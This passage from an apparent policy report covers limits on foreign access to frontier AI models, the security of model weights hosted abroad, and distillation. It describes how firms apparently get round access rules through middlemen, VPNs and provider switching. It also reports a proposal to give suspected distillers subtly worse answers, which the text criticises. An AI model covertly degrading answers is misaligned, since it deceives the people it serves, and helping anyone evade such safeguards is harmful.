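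| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Country | No service in unsupported regions, including China | ChatGPT and other products unavailable in China |
| Foreign ownership | No customers more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate | No similar percentage publicly known |
| Strongest cybersecurity models | Vetted organisations in Project Glasswing | Vetted defenders, including through the Daybreak programme |
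| Foreign public bodies given or offered access in 2026 | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | EU institutions, NATO bodies and Ukraine's government |

The ownership test is clear and fairly easy to apply when a company has an accurate shareholder register. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* mentions that the test could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The test would not exclude Steppe Compute, the imaginary Kazakh company whose Hong Kong shareholder owns 8%. It would also accept a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, which BIS's suspended rule on affiliates could catch. Like BIS's ultimate-parent rule, it might miss a firm that a Chinese citizen owns personally.

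Country limits are even weaker when applied to individuals. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. A model provider can ask for a foreign phone number or payment card, but people can buy those too.

Both companies choose customers individually for their most capable cybersecurity models. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Mythos 5 went first to a smaller group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. These descriptions are broad, and neither company has published a questionnaire as detailed as BIS's for validated end users.

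OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European businesses, governments and EU institutions, including the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026) adds that ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos within days. In September OpenAI offered Ukraine's government the Daybreak programme to help protect civilian infrastructure. Restricting use to civilian defence is hard to enforce in a country at war, because a flaw that an engineer repairs in a power company's software could also help a soldier attack a similar system in Russia.

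OpenAI can look for warning signs in its customers' requests, such as scans of a network the customer does not own. A chip exporter has no comparable view of what its customers are doing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Reading them all at a normal speed would take about 60,000 people working full time, so the monitoring has to be mostly automatic. NATO may also be unwilling to let an American company examine its most sensitive work.

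If a customer breaks the rules, the developer can close the customer's account within minutes. This is much faster than any penalty BIS can impose on a data centre, and it is effective against a customer that depends on the model every day. But the developer has a commercial interest in keeping profitable customers, and it decides for itself how closely to investigate them.

Foreign governments have little say in these decisions. On 30 June, although the export controls were gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. It had already restored the model for some US organisations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a September *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Britain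 is one of America's closest allies, so a formal alliance evidently does not guarantee access to a model. Some British officials feared that US companies were following the administration's protectionist line.

### American weights in a foreign data centre

A developer does not have to put its weights abroad to serve foreign customers. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 km from Virginia, so by the fibre formula used for location checks, a message could travel there and back in about 0.11 seconds, a delay few chatbot users would notice. Developers have stronger reasons than speed to host weights abroad, such as using the chips and electricity of a site like G42's campus, or serving customers whose laws require their data to stay in the country.

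Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic then has to trust the cloud company's security as well as its own, and also the landlord's security if the cloud company rents the building.

RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each describes the attackers a system at that level could probably stop. The examples on the right apply the levels to a foreign data centre.

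| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A customer tries common passwords |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals with limited effort | A hacker exploits a flaw the operator forgot to fix |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A rival pays a technician to copy the file |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | An intelligence agency breaks into the operator's network |
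| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An agency tampers with the servers before delivery |

Encryption is the basic protection for model weights. The developer can encrypt the weights before sending them and keep the key in the United States, so anyone who stole a disk in Abu Dhabi could not read them. But the chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the developer has to release the key to the server when the model starts. A local administrator with full control of that server might then be able to read the weights from its memory.

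Nvidia's confidential computing feature is meant to prevent a server's administrator from copying model weights. The server receives the key to decrypt the weights only after proving that it is running approved software, and the hardware keeps the weights isolated from the administrator while they are in use. But the feature also hides the workload from inspectors, so a government that wants both secure weights and visible workloads has to compromise. It is also less reliable against someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it, which is easier in a building that a foreign company controls.

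Staff access may matter more than the encryption. Suppose 40 employees can reach the unprotected weights, and each has a 1% chance per year of stealing them or giving in to pressure. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). With five employees, it is about 5%. Requiring two people to approve every access would reduce the risk further. RAND recommends cutting the number of people with access, and a developer can do this abroad by managing the model remotely and limiting local technicians to replacing broken parts.

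A data centre also needs to keep its customers away from the model's weights. Someone who only sends questions to the model has little chance of reaching them, but other customers may rent whole servers to run their own programs. One of them could exploit a flaw in the shared network to reach a server that holds the weights. Running the American model on its own servers and network would remove most of this risk, but the operator would have some idle chips that it could not rent to anyone else.

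A developer can also limit how much data leaves the building. If the model produces 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, its answers need only 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who used that whole connection to send out the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model would need about 290 days. The limit is much less helpful for a very large service, since at a million tokens a second the same theft would take about three days. It also doesn't stop someone with physical access from carrying the file out on a drive.

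The hardest case is a host government that orders local staff to help it get the weights. Steppe could not refuse a lawful order from Kazakhstan, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If the decryption key were held in the United States, officials could not get the weights just by seizing the disks. Protecting a running server from a determined state that controls the building is closer to SL5, a security level RAND considered out of reach in 2024. Moving the server to Texas would remove the foreign state's power over the building and its staff, though hackers could still attack over the internet.

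No law now specifically requires a developer to meet any of these levels before it sends weights abroad. BIS could require some of the same protections as a condition of a chip licence, but only for sites that still need a licence.

### Learning from the answers

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop a customer from training on its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model is not an exact copy. Five billion tokens of answers take up about 20 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a trillion-weight model, but they can contain thousands of examples of good programming or careful reasoning that would be expensive to write by hand.

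On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

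They also explain how the companies get around access rules. A Chinese developer can send its requests through a "transfer station", a middleman that passes them on from accounts in permitted countries. It can spread the work over several cloud providers and switch automatically when one blocks it. It can also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among its staff. Anthropic's ownership test does not help if the account belongs to a middleman that looks like an ordinary foreign customer.

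The agencies' most striking allegation is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine months after its ownership rule took effect, with its strongest safeguards yet, but these were mainly for blocking cyberattacks and other dangerous requests. A single question about how to sort a list is harmless, even if a competitor asks a million others like it.

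Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek took data from 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also published R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or confused the dates. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any restrictions to use it.

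The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $75,000, which would barely change the total. The larger saving would come from avoiding the cost of research and failed experiments, but the advisory does not estimate it.

In the main public reply, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, add that the advisory provided no evidence, and cite a July ministry statement that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

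The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the advisory calls it legitimate and useful. But the ministry avoids the more specific complaint about hidden identities and broken terms of use. An American start-up that downloads an open Chinese model and trains on its answers, as the licence may allow, is different from a company that uses a middleman to reach a service it knows is closed to it. The agencies could greatly strengthen their case by publishing some of the account records with customers' names removed.

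The agencies recommend that US developers look for signs of distillation, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, and share what they find with one another. Sharing is probably the most useful step, since a campaign spread over five providers may look ordinary to each of them. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, which could spoil a competitor's training data. Refusing to answer would be safer, because a wrongly suspected customer, such as a hospital, would otherwise get worse answers without knowing it.

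A Chinese company that distills a model still needs chips to train and run its own, so controls on computing power limit what it can do with the answers it collects from the original model.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or choose who uses them. A ban on exporting a closed model therefore restricts access only to abilities that published models lack. In the Fable 5 episode, for example, if Kimi K2.7 could produce the same attack, the June order took a useful product away from millions of people without keeping that ability from anyone willing to download Kimi.

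Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, so giving it to defenders first gives them time to repair their systems before attackers have something similar. Even a few months' head start is valuable, but a vetting process that takes half a year could use up most of the benefit, particularly for a foreign hospital or power company waiting for approval.

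Distillation can shorten this period, since a company that trains a new model on a closed model's answers may publish the result. But the new model may lack the most dangerous skills if the original developer's safeguards stopped the company from collecting answers about them.

Open models also weaken the commercial case for restriction. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, showing that by early September Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. The figures are limited evidence about the whole market because they leave out the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Still, a company in Jakarta that lost Fable 5 in June could switch to a Chinese model the same afternoon, and if it downloaded the weights, neither the US nor the Chinese government could cut off its access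 to that model.
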